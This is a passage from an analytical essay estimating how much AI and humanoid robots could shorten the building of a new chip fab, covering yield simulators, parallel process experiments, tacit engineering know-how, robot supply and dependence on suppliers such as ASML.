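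A simulator that predicted yield without any wafers would persuade the engineer, but a much weaker one would still be valuable. If it caught half the faults in the 13-pass example, the team would save 2.4 years. The evidence so far doesn't show that simulators can do even that. Lam Research warned that its simulator of a single etching step was not precisely predictive, and a new fab would have little data of its own for correcting such a model.

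A second way is to plan several passes ahead and run them at once. Suppose each pass normally leaves engineers with ten plausible fixes for the next one. Testing every combination of three successive fixes takes 1,000 wafers, or 40 lots, which cost $20 million at a round $20,000 a wafer. If one of the combinations is right, one pass replaces three. If better judgement narrows the ten fixes to four, the team needs only 64 wafers, which cost about $1.3 million.

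This works only for faults the engineers already suspect, not for those hidden behind other faults. An AI with good knowledge of other processes could identify more possible faults. How far ahead it could plan depends on how unusual the new fab's problems are, which is hard to know before the first wafers come out.

### Can AI recover skills that nobody wrote down?

TSMC sent experienced staff to Arizona, Rapidus sent its engineers to IBM, and the Shenzhen project recruited people who had worked at ASML. All three needed knowledge that was not written down, such as how a chamber behaves after cleaning or which alarms matter. An AI trained on published papers would lack this knowledge.

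AI could learn some of the practical know-how of chipmaking from machine logs, video of technicians at work and long interviews with retired engineers. Much of that material belongs to existing chipmakers and toolmakers. A newcomer would have only the engineers it could hire and the records of its own fab, which would start when the first tool arrived.

AI has an advantage over human experts because it can be copied. TSMC's best etching engineer can work in only one fab at a time, but a project that recovered the same skill once in an AI system could run copies of that system on every machine and every shift.

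Samsung's experience with high-bandwidth memory suggests how much time such knowledge could save. Samsung needed about 19 months to qualify its twelve-layer HBM3E with NVIDIA, and reportedly about four for a later generation. If most of the difference came from understanding what had gone wrong, an AI that supplied that understanding from the start could have saved Samsung more than a year. But Samsung found the heat problem by failing NVIDIA's tests, and an AI without those test results might not have found it any sooner.

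### How good would the robots have to be?

The sceptical engineer thinks that humanoid robots would add less than 1% to a fab's output. Fabs already move and process wafers automatically, and people mainly repair and maintain the machines. A robot that fitted the wrong seal in a $300 million scanner could do enormous damage, so robots would have to pass months of tests before a fab used them for this work. People are also quick to train. Entry-level programmes take 8 to 10 weeks, and a full technician's qualification takes about two years.

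This argument is convincing for a fab that is already running. It applies less to the 30 physical months in the critical path, most of which a newcomer spends on construction, installing tools and waiting for toolmakers. Robots that worked day and night could shorten all of these without handling any wafers.

A single project would have enough robots. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, makers of humanoid robots could build roughly 500,000 a year before running short of high-precision reducers, the gears that move a robot's joints accurately. That is about 30 times current output, which implies they now make about 17,000 a year. A fab employs only a few thousand people. McKinsey forecasts that the American chip industry will be short 90,000 skilled technicians, and at the higher rate makers could build that many robots in less than ten weeks.

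How far AI could shorten the build depends on whether robots can do the physical work. Connecting a tool to its gas lines in a cramped space below the cleanroom takes dexterity and judgement, and a leak can poison people or ruin wafers. The sceptical engineer thinks ordinary research is very unlikely to produce capable humanoid robots within ten years. AI Frontiers argues that an AI able to do all mental work could design the machinery for physical work fairly easily.

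The supply of robots would matter more if robots had to rebuild the whole supply chain. Epoch AI finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, though the rates for drones and some other established types differ widely from that average. Output cannot grow much faster until new factories open, so a project that relied on robots to expand ASML's suppliers would have to wait for those factories.

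### Would outside suppliers cooperate?

The critical path above assumes that toolmakers deliver on time. Even if AI cut a project's engineering to almost nothing, ASML might still need 12 to 18 months to deliver a scanner. To finish in 17 months, the project would then have to order its scanners before it broke ground. It would also need ASML to have spare capacity, or another buyer to give up its place in the queue.

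The sceptical engineer says this conclusion would change if AI helped ASML raise its output from about 65 EUV scanners a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML would have to increase output by about 75% a year. It would also need three times as many mirrors from Zeiss and three times as many lasers from TRUMPF, and both companies would depend on their own suppliers. Such growth would show that the main limit had been organisation rather than physics.

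An AI project could offer its suppliers the same AI it used itself. To benefit, they would have to give a customer's system access to designs, process records and faults that they now keep secret, even from each other. ASML might refuse, particularly if it thought the customer meant to build its own scanners later. Governments could also block the arrangement, since their export controls protect this knowledge.

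If suppliers refused to sell tools at any price, the project would have to develop its own, a much longer job for AI to speed up. Developing EUV lithography would probably take a follower 12 to 18 years, even with help from experienced component makers. An AI might shorten that by finding a simpler way to print chips, one of the breakthroughs that the sceptical engineer says could make ASML irrelevant. The new method would still need a light source or template that works for months in a fab, which none of today's alternatives has demonstrated.
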